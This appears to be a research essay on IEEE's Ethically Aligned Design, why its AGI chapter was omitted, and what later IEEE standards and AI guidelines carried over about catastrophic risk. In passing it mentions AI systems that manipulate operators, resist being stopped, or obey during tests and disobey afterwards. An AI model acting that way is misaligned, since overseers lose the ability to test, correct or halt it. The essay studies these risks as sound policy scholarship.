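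The 2019 edition's description of technical dependability, one of its three "pillars", also shows how much depended on the missing chapter. Technical dependability means that systems will "reliably, safely, and actively accomplish the objectives for which they were designed". The AGI committee's first concern was that the objective itself might be wrong, in which case pursuing it reliably would cause the harm. IEEE did add that systems should advance the human values "they were intended to reflect", which partly addresses this concern, but only readers who already knew about the problem would recognize it there.

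### Late, rejected or avoided?

At the end of the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked the committees on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (formerly mixed reality), whose chapters it had not been able to include "for timing reasons". IEEE said it could add the chapters to *Ethically Aligned Design* or include them in other IEEE publications once they had "completed their review and been accepted by IEEE". It gave no other reason there for leaving them out.

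The chapter may simply have been late. Volunteers wrote the guide, and IEEE described the three committees' work as ongoing. Bourgon and Mallah were still listed as chairs of the AGI committee, and Mallah also sat on the Initiative's Executive Committee, so nobody had disbanded the group or shut its leaders out. Near the front, the book also names and thanks the people who wrote on the subject, which would be unusual if the aim had been to hide it.

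But the AGI committee had not started late. Its chapter and the weapons chapter were two of the original eight, and each had been through two rounds of public comment. Five chapters were new in 2017, and four of them were ready for the 2019 edition. If time had been the only problem, the newer chapters should have been more likely to miss the deadline. "Timing reasons" doesn't explain what delayed the AGI and weapons chapters.

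IEEE's review, which had become stricter since the drafts, is the most obvious possible explanation for the missing chapter. In 2017 IEEE reported that the Initiative planned to have its members vote on turning candidate recommendations into full ones, using the Standards Association's consensus procedures. For the final text, IEEE also listed tests of whether each chapter was mature, consistent with the others, and in agreement with IEEE's existing policy statements. Reviewers also considered IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it was likely to become active.

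Maturity would have been the hardest test for the AGI committee to meet. Corrigibility was still an unsolved problem, so even a reviewer who wasn't hostile to the subject could reasonably doubt that the advice on it was ready to become a recommendation. Neutrality is a less convincing obstacle, because IEEE was already active in personal data and algorithmic bias, where it was developing standards, and the personal data chapter passed. IEEE did not report that anyone had rejected the AGI chapter, and its use of "once" in referring to the chapters' acceptance suggests that it expected them to pass. Delay and review are therefore compatible explanations, since the chapter could have been late because it was still under review or because its authors were still revising it to meet the higher standard.

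The case for deliberate avoidance starts with the 2017 overview, which put four of the thirteen chapters under "Future Technology Concerns". All three missing chapters came from those four. Only 4 of the 286 possible sets of three chapters fit that description, so if chapters had been late at random, the probability of this outcome would have been about 1 in 70. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. Someone who suspects that IEEE wanted a less controversial book can also point out that autonomous weapons and superintelligence were the two most disputed subjects in the drafts.

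The calculation rules out random delay, but the chapters could still have been late together for an ordinary reason, without anyone wanting them gone. Subjects that an editor would call future concerns are likely to be unsettled, and committees take longer to agree on unsettled subjects.

Extended reality is the hardest of the three missing chapters to explain as avoidance of an embarrassing subject. It covers virtual and augmented reality, which raise ethical questions about identity, privacy and what headsets reveal about their wearers. Companies were already selling the equipment, and engineers could discuss it without risking ridicule. If IEEE had wanted to remove embarrassing subjects, affective computing would have been a better target, since it deals with machines that imitate love or fear, yet that chapter stayed. An unfinished review is the better explanation because it accounts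 for all three omissions, and avoidance easily accounts for only two.

The AGI chapter was most likely left out of the 2019 edition because it had not passed a review that had become stricter. The word "alleged" shows that somebody involved in the guide was uncomfortable with the subject. That discomfort may have slowed the review, but there is no sign that it was the reason the chapter was left out.

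How the guide was organized also played a part. In 2017, IEEE expected that the final version would very likely be organized by theme or principle instead of by committee. That would have spread the AGI committee's advice across passages on transparency, accountability and testing, and IEEE could hardly have left it all out at once. Some of the advice might then have survived without the argument about superintelligence that explained its purpose. Because the 2019 edition mostly kept one chapter per committee, coverage of the whole subject depended on a single chapter being ready.

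### The chapter that came back

The later history of the extended reality chapter suggests that IEEE did intend to publish the missing chapters elsewhere, as it had written. The organisers of a separate IEEE programme on the ethics of extended reality say on an IEEE page that they are continuing work outlined in "the Extended Reality chapter of Ethically Aligned Design". *Who Owns Our Second Lives* (2021), an IEEE report on virtual clones and identity, cites the same chapter as its starting point. House of Beautiful Business' *Extended Reality (XR) Ethics*, which followed an event held with IEEE, gives the chapter its own entry in a list of resources. All three use the committee's new name, so they probably refer to a revised chapter rather than the mixed reality chapter in the 2017 draft.

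The subject then gained more room than it would have had in the guide. According to Voices of VR's *XR Ethics White Paper Invitation from Launch of the IEEE Global Initiative*, the new programme held its first meeting on 5 February 2021 and planned a white paper for designers, developers and policymakers. It could also recruit from several IEEE groups already writing standards for virtual and augmented reality. IEEE wanted the programme to publish white papers, run workshops and request new standards projects.

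The same notice covered both chapters, but nothing comparable has been found for the AGI chapter. It is unclear whether IEEE ever published a revised version. The lack of references to one is weak evidence that it didn't, because a chapter posted without publicity might not attract any. But if no revised version appeared, "timing reasons" can explain the chapter's absence in March 2019 but not in the years that followed.

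The difference may have come mainly from who would use each chapter, and little from controversy. Extended reality had products, customers and working groups that could use an ethics chapter as soon as it was ready. The AGI committee's main readers were a few laboratories and research institutes, and several of their staff had written the chapter or the papers it cited. Those staff could publish new work faster through their own organisations than through an IEEE review, and they may have lost interest in the IEEE process.

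IEEE's later record weakens the claim that blending the topics displaced a better, separate safety document, even though the blended guide ended up without the chapter. By 2021 IEEE had shown that it would give a subject from the guide its own programme, but that subject had an industry's backing. In 2019 it had a draft on superintelligence, two experienced chairs and an open invitation to publish the draft separately, and apparently no document followed. It must have been even less likely to produce one from nothing in 2016.

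## Did the IEEE's name make long-term AI risk respectable among engineers?

The IEEE gave people who already worried about long-term AI risk a respectable place to write about it. There is much less evidence that its name changed what other engineers thought. AI researchers became more supportive of safety work after 2016, but they had several stronger reasons than a chapter in an IEEE draft.

### What a professional body could lend

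Most engineers don't have time to work through the arguments about superintelligence, so they judge them partly by who is making them. In 2016 those people were philosophers and staff at a few small nonprofits. An engineer who had never heard of MIRI would know the IEEE from its journals or the Wi-Fi standard, and might assume that its committees had screened out cranks. The disclaimers gave no grounds for that assumption, but a hurried reader could easily make it.

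The chapters on familiar subjects could also bring in readers, but only if people read beyond the chapter they came for.

The IEEE's name could also make safety work less risky for a person's career. Suppose an engineer wants to spend part of her time on corrigibility. She values the work at 10 points and would lose 40 if she were taken for a crank. If she puts the chance of that at 30 per cent, her expected loss is 12 points and she drops the idea. If she can show her manager an IEEE document that treats the subject seriously, and this cuts the chance to 20 per cent, her expected loss falls to 8 and she goes ahead. This effect would mostly reach people who were already close to acting, and a survey of opinions could miss it because their opinion of AI risk wouldn't have changed.

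The enthusiasm of Winfield, a roboticist, shows that the IEEE's standing attracted experts to the Initiative. He was delighted by the IEEE's "reach and traction" abroad and thought the work would need "influential advocates" to make a difference. But his post, written two weeks after the first draft came out, does not mention superintelligence, the Initiative's most speculative subject, and gives no sign that the IEEE's name drew him towards it.

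### What the participants said they wanted

MIRI announced several times that it had contributed to the work, but did not explain why. Bourgon, of MIRI, had co-chaired the committee. When the first draft appeared, MIRI counted the release among its "big news" and noted that it had helped draft the section on AGI. In MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), Bourgon listed the IEEE work under "general activities", alongside new administrative staff and press coverage, and wrote that technical research would remain the top priority.

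MIRI had something to gain from a respected partner. Bourgon reported that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had published reviews that were "generally quite critical" of the institute's research. He also wanted to hold more workshops for varied academic audiences. A reasonable guess is that MIRI saw the IEEE as a way to reach people who doubted it. But MIRI had other ways to reach professionals. In 2016 one of its researchers, Andrew Critch, spoke to the Society for Risk Analysis on superintelligence as a top priority, a blunter message than anything in the IEEE chapter.

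Mallah came closer to stating a purpose. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016), a podcast released on 30 December, he described himself as "sort of representing FLI's positions" at the IEEE on autonomous weapons and long-term AI safety. He was pleased that, by his account, the United Nations had taken the report seriously, and he said it might have influenced the decision to take up autonomous weapons formally the next year. He claimed no similar success for the AGI chapter, though it had been public for less than three weeks.

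Elsewhere in the podcast, Mallah and his colleagues discussed how AI safety was becoming mainstream, a change that, on the legitimacy reading, was partly due to the IEEE. Mallah said that papers from DeepMind and Google Brain had "lent additional credibility" to the field. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute who had just joined DeepMind, pointed to a conference in Puerto Rico and to workshops that mainstream researchers had helped organise at major AI conferences. David Stanley, a project coordinator, thought the institute itself had helped "legitimize the field". None of them mentioned the IEEE when discussing this change, although Mallah sat on the Initiative's Executive Committee.

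The Future of Humanity Institute, where committee member Carrick Flynn worked, expected the document to "inform key stakeholders" about how to advance technology in humanity's interests. Three of its researchers attended the symposium in The Hague. The institute described the AGI discussion there as being about how to build safe and beneficial systems "today and in the near to mid future" while also advancing innovation. An engineer would not have found that description alarming or learned much about superintelligence from it.

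Safety advocates also helped set up the body whose approval was supposed to make their subject respectable, so these organisations were not outsiders whose arguments the IEEE weighed and then endorsed. Richard Mallah joined the Initiative's founding team in December 2015, four months before the public launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's staff biography, *Richard Mallah*. The chapter was therefore partly a result of the acceptance safety advocates had already won. The connection may still have helped them personally, since both the institute's biography and one from Long Now Boston list Mallah's IEEE posts among his qualifications.

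### Who answered the call for comments

The IEEE invited public comments on the 2017 draft and published them unedited. *EADv2 Feedback* lists 73 submissions. The submitters include the chip maker Intel, the accounting firm EY, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a Canadian faith and science forum, and a retired head of nuclear reactor safety research at the University of Stuttgart. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute are not among them, presumably because their staff could give their views directly to the committee.

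Sixteen of the submissions, or 22 per cent, came from teams of students at the University of Virginia, almost all of them identified as engineering students. The teams name 78 people in total. So many teams from one university suggest a class assignment. If so, the IEEE's name had put a document with a chapter on superintelligence in front of dozens of young engineers who had not gone looking for one, which a paper from MIRI probably could not have done in 2018. An assignment would show that a teacher thought the guide worth reading, but not which chapters persuaded the students.

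GoodAI also responded, but it had already sponsored a challenge to speed up the search for general AI, as MIRI (2016) reported in its December newsletter. Its interest in the guide is therefore poor evidence that the IEEE brought new people to AGI.

Only two of the first eight submissions in the file deal with the AGI chapter or with superintelligence. Eight is too small a sample to estimate the proportion for all 73, but these submissions give some idea of what concerned the other readers.

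Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, made 18 numbered comments, one of them on the last page of the AGI chapter. He thought the recommendation was sound in theory, but wrote that companies often failed to do such things even with existing automated systems, because managers put schedule and cost first. He wanted the law to make companies bear the cost of the accidents they cause. He also asked how companies would manage with more general values if they could not build basic safety into today's machines.

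Vlad's comment supports both readings of the guide. He didn't ridicule the chapter or ask the IEEE to remove it, and he treated its advice as ordinary engineering work, as we would expect if he accepted it. But he discussed the chapter as though it were about ordinary machines, and nothing in the comment suggests he saw a new kind of danger.

Nathan Obrien, by contrast, wrote at length about that danger. He retold Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and warned that a slight mistake in programming a system's goals could be disastrous. He also objected to the guide's subtitle, which gave priority to human well-being, because an AI told to make people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He suggested "A Vision for a Good and Aligned Artificial Intelligence" instead. His point is sharp because it applies the AGI committee's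 concern about badly specified objectives to the guide's own subtitle. But his references for the disaster scenarios are Bostrom's book, a blog post about it and an article in *The Economist*. He had apparently learned about the risk from them and was trying to persuade the IEEE to take it more seriously.

The remaining six wrote about other subjects, including emotion-detecting software, user interfaces and the failures of self-regulation. Karen Rivoire, who worked in human resources, asked the IEEE to stop using images of "men and robots taking over" because, she said, experience with sustainability had shown that fear-mongering doesn't work. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, commented only on human rights and warned that its silence on a section should not count as endorsement. Silence doesn't show rejection either, since someone who skipped the AGI chapter may have thought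 it absurd, agreed with every word, or had no expertise to offer.

### Summaries and a hostile reply

Technologists who heard about the first draft from the press learned little about superintelligence. Digital Watch's *IEEE publishes a draft guide on ethics and artificial intelligence* included the safety and beneficence of AGI and superintelligence as one item in a list of topics. Kaufman's (2016) *IEEE Publishes First Draft Guidelines for ‘Ethically Aligned’ AI* opened with the document's length, its hundred or so contributors and unnamed "pitfalls inherent in the new field".

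The Morning Paper, a blog that explains computer science research to software engineers, gave a fuller account. Its post covered five of the eight chapters in IEEE's draft, including the one on AGI but not those on weapons, economics and law. It relayed the advice about a safety mindset and quoted the warning about small defects in very capable systems, along with the comparison to rebuilding a brain. An engineer who read the post would have seen the committee's two technical claims presented neutrally.

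But the blogger offered no opinion on them. The values chapter led him to ask whether a machine should learn the norms of an industry that treats women badly, and the section on business methods reminded him of a recent scandal over internet-connected toys. In his afterword he called for regulation and discussed how to remove racial and gender bias from a learned model. The word "superintelligence" appears only in the chapter title. He mentioned that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was already on his list of papers to cover, so this blog's readers would probably have heard about the technical side of the subject without the IEEE.

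The strongest reaction came from an opponent, the research team at Artificial General Intelligence Inc., which posted a reply on 12 January 2017 accusing the IEEE of spreading "hype and fear". The team argued that nobody had shown AGI was close and that the IEEE had failed to separate pure research from product engineering. They feared that rules meant for products such as driverless cars would slow academic work. They also claimed that an AGI bound by the IEEE's ethics would be a slave and might justly revolt. That warning is hard to reconcile with their claim that there was nothing to worry about, and it is close to the scenario that worries safety researchers.

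Despite its faults, the reply is evidence against the strongest version of the dilution charge. The company that wrote it focused almost entirely on the AGI material, despite all the other topics, and thought the IEEE's recommendations mattered enough to threaten its field. But a company with AGI in its name was very likely to notice that material, while an engineer who designs power supplies had no such reason to look for it.

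Some experts outside the IEEE were also skeptical of long-term AI risk. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, concluded that the "claimed 'existential threats'" from AI seemed "at best uninformed", as MIRI (2017) reported in its February newsletter, two months after the first draft of Ethically Aligned Design.

### What AI researchers said in surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has led repeated surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. One question asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. Grace and her colleagues reported the 2016 results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

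| Survey | Respondents | Where they had published | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | two machine learning conferences | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | the same two conferences | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | six leading AI venues | 70% |

Support for more safety research rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. The true change may be larger, because respondents were asked to compare with the current level of effort. Society was doing more safety research in 2022 than in 2016, so a researcher with a fixed idea of the right amount should have become less likely to ask for more.

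The figures may be skewed, because only about a fifth of the invited researchers took part in 2016 and about a sixth in 2022, and people who care about the subject may be more likely to answer. The definition of safety research was also broad. It included making systems easier for people to interpret as well as studying long-term existential risk, so respondents could want more of it without fearing a catastrophe. Researchers have also disputed what opinion surveys in this field show. In late 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe criticised Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, for what MIRI called an inaccurate summary of a survey on superintelligence.

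Even if the rise is real, the surveys can't link it to the IEEE, because they included no question about whether respondents had read the guide. If 5 per cent of AI researchers read the AGI chapter and it persuaded a quarter of them, which seems generous, the total would rise by 1.25 points. A survey of 352 people has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it couldn't reliably detect an effect that small.

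AI researchers are also the wrong group for this test, because they make up a small part of the engineering profession and could judge safety research by reading it or asking colleagues at DeepMind. Many IEEE members worked on power grids, antennas or medical devices, and had more reason to rely on their professional body's opinion of a subject outside their field. If the IEEE's name had an effect, it was probably greatest among these engineers, but there appears to be no comparable series of surveys of them.

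### Other reasons for the change

Most of the obvious causes of the field's new respectability came before the first draft. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held the Puerto Rico conference that Krakovna remembered. That month it also published an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. According to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, the institute then awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round of grants for this work, after Elon Musk donated $10 million. In its *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by its grant recipients, who had also organised or taken part in 87 workshops.

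Such a grant affects careers more directly than a citation does. Recipients got about $176,000 on average. A professor who can hire a student to work on safety, and publish the results at a respected conference, doesn't need an IEEE chapter to justify the subject to colleagues.

Technical conferences had also been including the subject. The Future of Life Institute's programme for a workshop on AI, ethics and safety in Phoenix in February 2016, two months before the IEEE launched its Initiative, lists talks by Russell and Christiano and one by Benja Fallenstein titled "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed that summer. Much of its influence came from the way authors at a leading industrial laboratory had turned the worry into experiments that machine learning researchers could run. Krakovna singled it out as a sign that AI researchers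 were starting to define safety problems for themselves.

The IEEE was not alone in combining long-term and present concerns. The organisers of *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Oxford workshop in July 2016, listed existential risk in their call alongside the ethics of medicine, social care and autonomous vehicles. They complained that much of the debate had taken place in a "scientific vacuum", without the experience of people who build AI. If discussing long-term risk alongside present concerns made it more respectable, such workshops contributed too.

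Weeks after the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Asilomar principles gave AI safety another endorsement. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that a number of top AI researchers had signed them. An AI researcher who wanted to defend an interest in catastrophic risk could now cite well-known colleagues who had signed a statement about it, which is a better defense than citing a draft whose publisher disclaimed its contents.

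After that, AI improved quickly, and systems that wrote fluent text and working code made it harder to call general AI a fantasy. ChatGPT cannot have caused the rise in the surveys, because OpenAI released it after the 2022 round, and the share barely moved the following year. Earlier progress in AI could have caused much of the rise, as could the growth of safety research.

### How to isolate the IEEE's effect

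An experiment could separate the effect of the name from the effect of the argument. Researchers would give working engineers the same chapter on AGI, with the IEEE's name on half the copies and MIRI's on the rest. Within each group, some would get the chapter alone and others would get it with chapters on privacy and law. This would show whether the name helps, whether including familiar subjects helps, and whether either works without the other. It would be better to measure what the engineers do afterwards, such as signing up for a course on AI safety, than what they believe, because the career argument predicts that behaviour will change even among engineers whose opinions don't.

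If about half of engineers would sign up anyway, such a study would need roughly 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. It would also measure the IEEE's influence on engineers who have heard about AI and extinction for years, and its name may have influenced them more in 2016, before they had heard so much about it.

To learn about that period, a researcher would have to trace people who read the drafts at the time. The Virginia students are the most promising group, because they probably read the guide for a class rather than out of prior interest. If classmates from the same years had a different assignment, the researcher could compare how many in each group later took up safety work, and ask those who did where they first came across the subject. With only 78 students, even a large effect might not be detectable,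 but a few who remembered the AGI chapter would be better evidence for the IEEE's influence than anything in the surveys.

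## What did the standards and guidelines that followed carry over?

Almost nothing about superintelligence passed from the drafts into the IEEE's standards. By December 2017 the IEEE had approved eleven standards projects alongside the guide, and none dealt with AGI. The closest, on fail-safe design, became a published standard in 2024 and mainly covers systems that break down. The omission matters because a standard can reach engineers who never read discussion papers. A customer can require it in a contract, and an auditor can check whether the supplier followed it. But the IEEE was not unusual, because most other AI guidelines of the period also had little or nothing about AGI.

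### The first eleven projects

According to IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the 2017 draft, the two drafts and the Initiative's members inspired the P7000 series, which then had these projects:

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Personal data | P7002 (privacy), P7004 (children and students), P7005 (employees), P7006 (personal AI agents) |
| Ethics in the design process | P7000 |
| Transparency | P7001 |
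| Algorithmic bias | P7003 |
| Shared concepts for ethical robotics | P7007 |
| Nudging | P7008 |
| Fail-safe design | P7009 |
| Well-being metrics | P7010 |

Personal data had one of the eight chapters in the 2016 draft but four of the eleven projects.

Some of the AGI committee's advice has counterparts on this list. Under P7000, designers should look for ethical problems from the start of a project. P7001 is about helping users understand a system's decisions, and IEEE's example was an event recorder in a self-driving car. P7008 covers nudges, which IEEE defined broadly enough to include hidden manipulation of a user's behaviour or emotions. But designers build that kind of manipulation into a product on purpose, whereas the AGI committee worried about a system that manipulates its operators because doing so serves its objective.

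IEEE encouraged the Initiative's members to propose projects based on their work, so the AGI committee could have proposed one. There is no sign that it did, but that alone proves little. If each of the eleven projects had been equally likely to come from any of the eight original chapters, the chance of none coming from the AGI chapter would have been (7/8)¹¹, or about 23 per cent.

### Where P7009 came from

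John C. Havens, the Initiative's executive director, submitted the project request, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), in May 2017. IEEE's Reliability Society and Computer Society jointly sponsored the project. Danit Gal, an active member of the Initiative, was its first chair. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *Danit Gal* lists her as an associate fellow, so she probably knew people who studied long-term AI. Neither she nor Havens was among the six members IEEE listed for the AGI committee in 2016. The request does not mention AGI or name any committee as the source of the idea.

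According to the request, systems that keep running after a malfunction can harm people and the environment, so developers and operators need clear criteria for safely ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations." The request estimated that about 30 people would take part and have a draft ready for a vote in December 2018.

They took nearly five years longer. Wallace, the group's later chair, dates the vote to between November 2023 and March 2024 in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, his introduction to the literature behind the standard. IEEE approved the standard in May 2024 and published it in July (IEEE, 2024).

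### Breakdowns and bad objectives

The project did address one kind of failure that the AGI chapter describes. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) lists three causes of failure: stress from the operating environment, worn components, and a system's inadequate model of its environment. The last is close to distributional shift. For example, a delivery robot that learned to drive on dry streets might misjudge its braking distance on ice, and a fail-safe could stop it when its wheels began to slip.

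A fail-safe needs some sign of failure to trigger it, but a system that pursues a badly chosen objective, the AGI committee's main concern, may be working perfectly. For example, software that marks undelivered parcels as delivered has no worn part or faulty sensor, and its scores look excellent. IEEE's abstract of the standard mentions neither wrong objectives nor systems that resist being stopped.

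The committee had also wanted systems to be safe by design, with fail-safes only as a backup, but it was the fail-safes that IEEE turned into a standard.

The literature search for the standard is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Wallace gives the 40 search terms used to find relevant publications, including "defec", "fail.safe" and "reliab" (a dot stands for any character). None is specific to AGI, and none mentions objectives, rewards or corrigibility. He warns that the terms did not limit what the group could look for, and that a publication's presence on the list does not show that it influenced the standard.

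The project seems to have become less ambitious in one respect. The 2017 request promised "clear procedures for measuring, testing, and certifying" how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. IEEE (2024) left that sentence out of the published scope. The group may have found it hard to agree on such a scale even for ordinary failures.

In November 2024 IEEE approved a follow-on project, P7009.1, on interventions for when a system in use behaves anomalously. The project, as described in IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, could in principle cover a capable system that pursues the wrong aim. But Wallace's search terms for it include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident", which come from fields where people survive most accidents and can study them afterwards.

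### What standards-making selects for

In *Standards for AI Governance*, a Future of Humanity Institute report, Cihon (2019) gave an explanation that doesn't depend on how IEEE arranged its guide. Companies adopt some standards willingly because everybody gains from using the same one, such as a standard that lets any phone call any other. Other standards, such as pollution rules, burden a company for the benefit of outsiders, so somebody has to enforce them. Cihon argued that enforcement gets harder the further a standard is from ordinary market transactions. Customers can insist on a robot that stops safely, but nobody buys the basic research that might lead to AGI. Cihon wrote that standards for fundamental research were "without precedent".

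Testing is another obstacle. Suppose a standard requires a robot to stop on command, and an inspector runs 1,000 trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and typical of normal use, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, she would need about 3 million such trials. She can't test a superintelligence because none exists, and if one did, it might obey during the tests and disobey afterwards.

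Standards bodies also work by consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. Cihon noted that groups can often reach it through small changes that make compromise easier. He thought the process could help settle which AI research was mature enough to standardise. Work on an unsolved problem such as corrigibility would have struggled to qualify. The fail-safe standard shows how heavily working groups can rely on settled knowledge. By Wallace's count, 365 of the 505 publications listed as behind it (72 per cent) are systematic syntheses of earlier research, which can be written only once a subject has a sizeable literature.

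These obstacles would have kept superintelligence out of the standards even if IEEE had given it a separate document, so the lack of a standard on it is poor evidence that blending ethics with safety diluted attention to catastrophic risk.

But they do not explain everything, because standards can also govern how an organisation works, and the AGI committee's advice on review boards would have suited a standard of that kind. An auditor can check whether a laboratory has appointed outside experts and written down which events trigger a special review, without knowing how to build a corrigible system. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), works in roughly this way. Cihon reported that organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certifications in 2017, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility.

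Nobody was pushing for a standard for AI laboratories. Cihon thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely "without concerted effort from the AI community", and he described leading research organisations that shared his concerns as "conspicuously absent" from standards work. He recommended P7009 and P7001, the transparency project, to researchers interested in long-term development. Even a P7000 project on AGI might have had little force. Cihon preferred ISO as a venue because governments wrote ISO standards into regulation, and he could find no regulation that incorporated IEEE standards.

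### The IEEE's work on advanced AI since 2019

The IEEE now writes about AI safety more than it did in 2019, but mostly about systems already in use. Seven months after the release of ChatGPT, IEEE SA's *Communique of the IEEE Standards Association on Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2023) called for attention to standards that would protect scientific integrity and public safety. The current ethics programme, Global Initiative 2.0, plans a report on building a "Safety First Principle" into AI from the outset. IEEE also wants the programme to recruit "AI Safety Champions" and explore standards for generative AI. The "Safety First Principle" sounds like the AGI committee's "safe by design", but IEEE's description of the programme doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and disinformation is the only danger it singles out for immediate attention.

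The certification programme has even less to do with catastrophic risk. IEEE launched it in 2018 to certify transparency, accountability and the control of algorithmic bias, and later renamed it CertifAIEd and added privacy.

One project, P3395 on safeguards for AI models, does address catastrophic risk. IEEE approved it in September 2023. According to IEEE's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, it addresses "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published three months earlier by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, uses the same four categories in the same order. The wording almost certainly comes from that paper, and nothing in it resembles *Ethically Aligned Design*.

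So a document devoted to catastrophic risk seems to have shaped an IEEE project within months, while Ethically Aligned Design, which mixed safety with ethics, had apparently produced nothing similar in almost seven years. This is the strongest evidence of dilution in the IEEE's record. But by 2023 ChatGPT and public warnings from prominent researchers had made catastrophic risk much easier to raise, and a similar paper might have had no effect in 2016. The project was also still unfinished in April 2026, so it is not yet clear whether a working group can turn "rogue AI" into requirements.

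On the same day, IEEE approved P3396, a recommended practice on AI risk, safety and trustworthiness. Tong, Cortês and colleagues set out the framework behind it in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*. They separate risks in how people build or operate a system from risks in its outputs and their effects, and argue that the governance of generative AI should prioritize the second kind. The AGI committee had instead stressed how people build systems.

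IEEE has also begun to develop standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. Its choices seem to fit Cihon's argument. IEEE approved a technical framework for the commercial use of agents in September 2025. In February 2026 IEEE SA (2026) approved projects on agents for materials research and for managing food waste in schools. In the spring it added a project on industrial agents, which IEEE Computer Society (2026) expects to help manufacturers buy and test such agents. All of this work has identifiable users, and none of it is about keeping control of an agent more capable than its operators.

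Affective computing, which kept its chapter in 2019, carried over better than AGI did. IEEE's *PARs Under Development* lists two published documents on machines that imitate empathy. The second, from 2026, covers general-purpose AI systems that act as a user's partner. Companies sell such products, so they can apply a standard on them.

### What other guidelines covered

Four reviews cover AI guidelines more generally. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analyzes documents found by systematic search and coded by hand. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compares a smaller set of major guidelines and marks which topics each one covers. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) maps prominent statements of principles from governments, companies and others. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) assembles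 the largest collection.

| Review | Documents | Coding scheme | Category nearest to AGI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 principles | avoiding harm |
| Hagendorff | 22 | over 20 topics | safety and cybersecurity |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 47 principles in 8 themes | long-term effects |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 principles, plus time horizon | long-term impact |

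None of the reviews made AGI or existential risk a principle or topic of its own. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents. They reported that when guidelines called for avoiding harm, they mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. The less common harms they reported included loss of skills, damage to infrastructure and effects on long-term social well-being. IEEE listed the same three in the opening paragraph of its 2017 overview. Jobin and colleagues had the 2017 draft in their sample, so they may have taken these harms from the overview and found no place in their scheme for the AGI chapter.

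Fjeld and colleagues came closer to measuring concern about catastrophe. About a third of their documents included a call for developers to consider long-term effects, which Fjeld and colleagues classed as part of professional responsibility. But that category is too broad to isolate concern about catastrophe, because it could include documents that discussed only jobs or the environment. Corrêa and colleagues classified documents by the time horizon of the problems they addressed, and found that very few focused on the long term. One of their principles combined human-centredness with "alignment", meaning general agreement with human values, so the narrower technical problem of alignment was as easy to miss there as in the IEEE's drafts.

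Hagendorff was the most direct about what the guidelines left out, and listed malevolent AGI and existential threats to humanity among the subjects that they covered rarely or never. Yet at least 4 of the 22 documents in his sample, or 18 per cent, did cover AGI. These were the 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Asilomar principles, the OpenAI Charter, which is almost entirely about AGI, and the Beijing AI Principles. The Beijing principles, which a group of Chinese institutions published in May 2019, called for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Hagendorff's table included a row for the protection of whistleblowers, which only a few guidelines mentioned, so it could reasonably have included one for AGI.

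The reviews therefore understate how often guidelines dealt with AGI. Reviewers looking for common principles tend to miss uncommon subjects, and a chapter on superintelligence can be counted under "safety" along with advice on passwords. The reviews' four samples also overlap, so their findings are not independent.

Even allowing for this, the omission was general. Most of these guidelines came from bodies that had never drafted an AGI chapter, and they left the subject out too. The IEEE's drafts were unusual for including it. The cause was more likely something that governments, companies and professional bodies shared, such as doubt about whether AGI was a real prospect or difficulty agreeing on advice about it. The Beijing principles show that these difficulties could be overcome. They contain one short recommendation on AGI and were published two months after IEEE's 2019 edition, which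 left the subject out.

### Traces of the text

The reviews can't show whether later writers drew on *Ethically Aligned Design*, because they count how often principles appear. If two guidelines both include transparency, one may have borrowed it from the other, or both may have drawn on a third document or on ordinary professional sense. Firmer evidence would be a citation, an unusual phrase in common, or a participant's account of which documents a committee considered.

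There is some evidence that later standards drew on the guide as a whole. IEEE credits the guide's drafts with inspiring the P7000 series. In May 2026, the IEEE Computer Society announced a standards project on teaching software that adapts to each learner, and wrote that the standard "incorporates and promotes the principles of ethically aligned design". The lower case suggests that the phrase may have become an ordinary term for good practice.

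For the AGI chapter, no comparable trace has turned up in any later standard or guideline.

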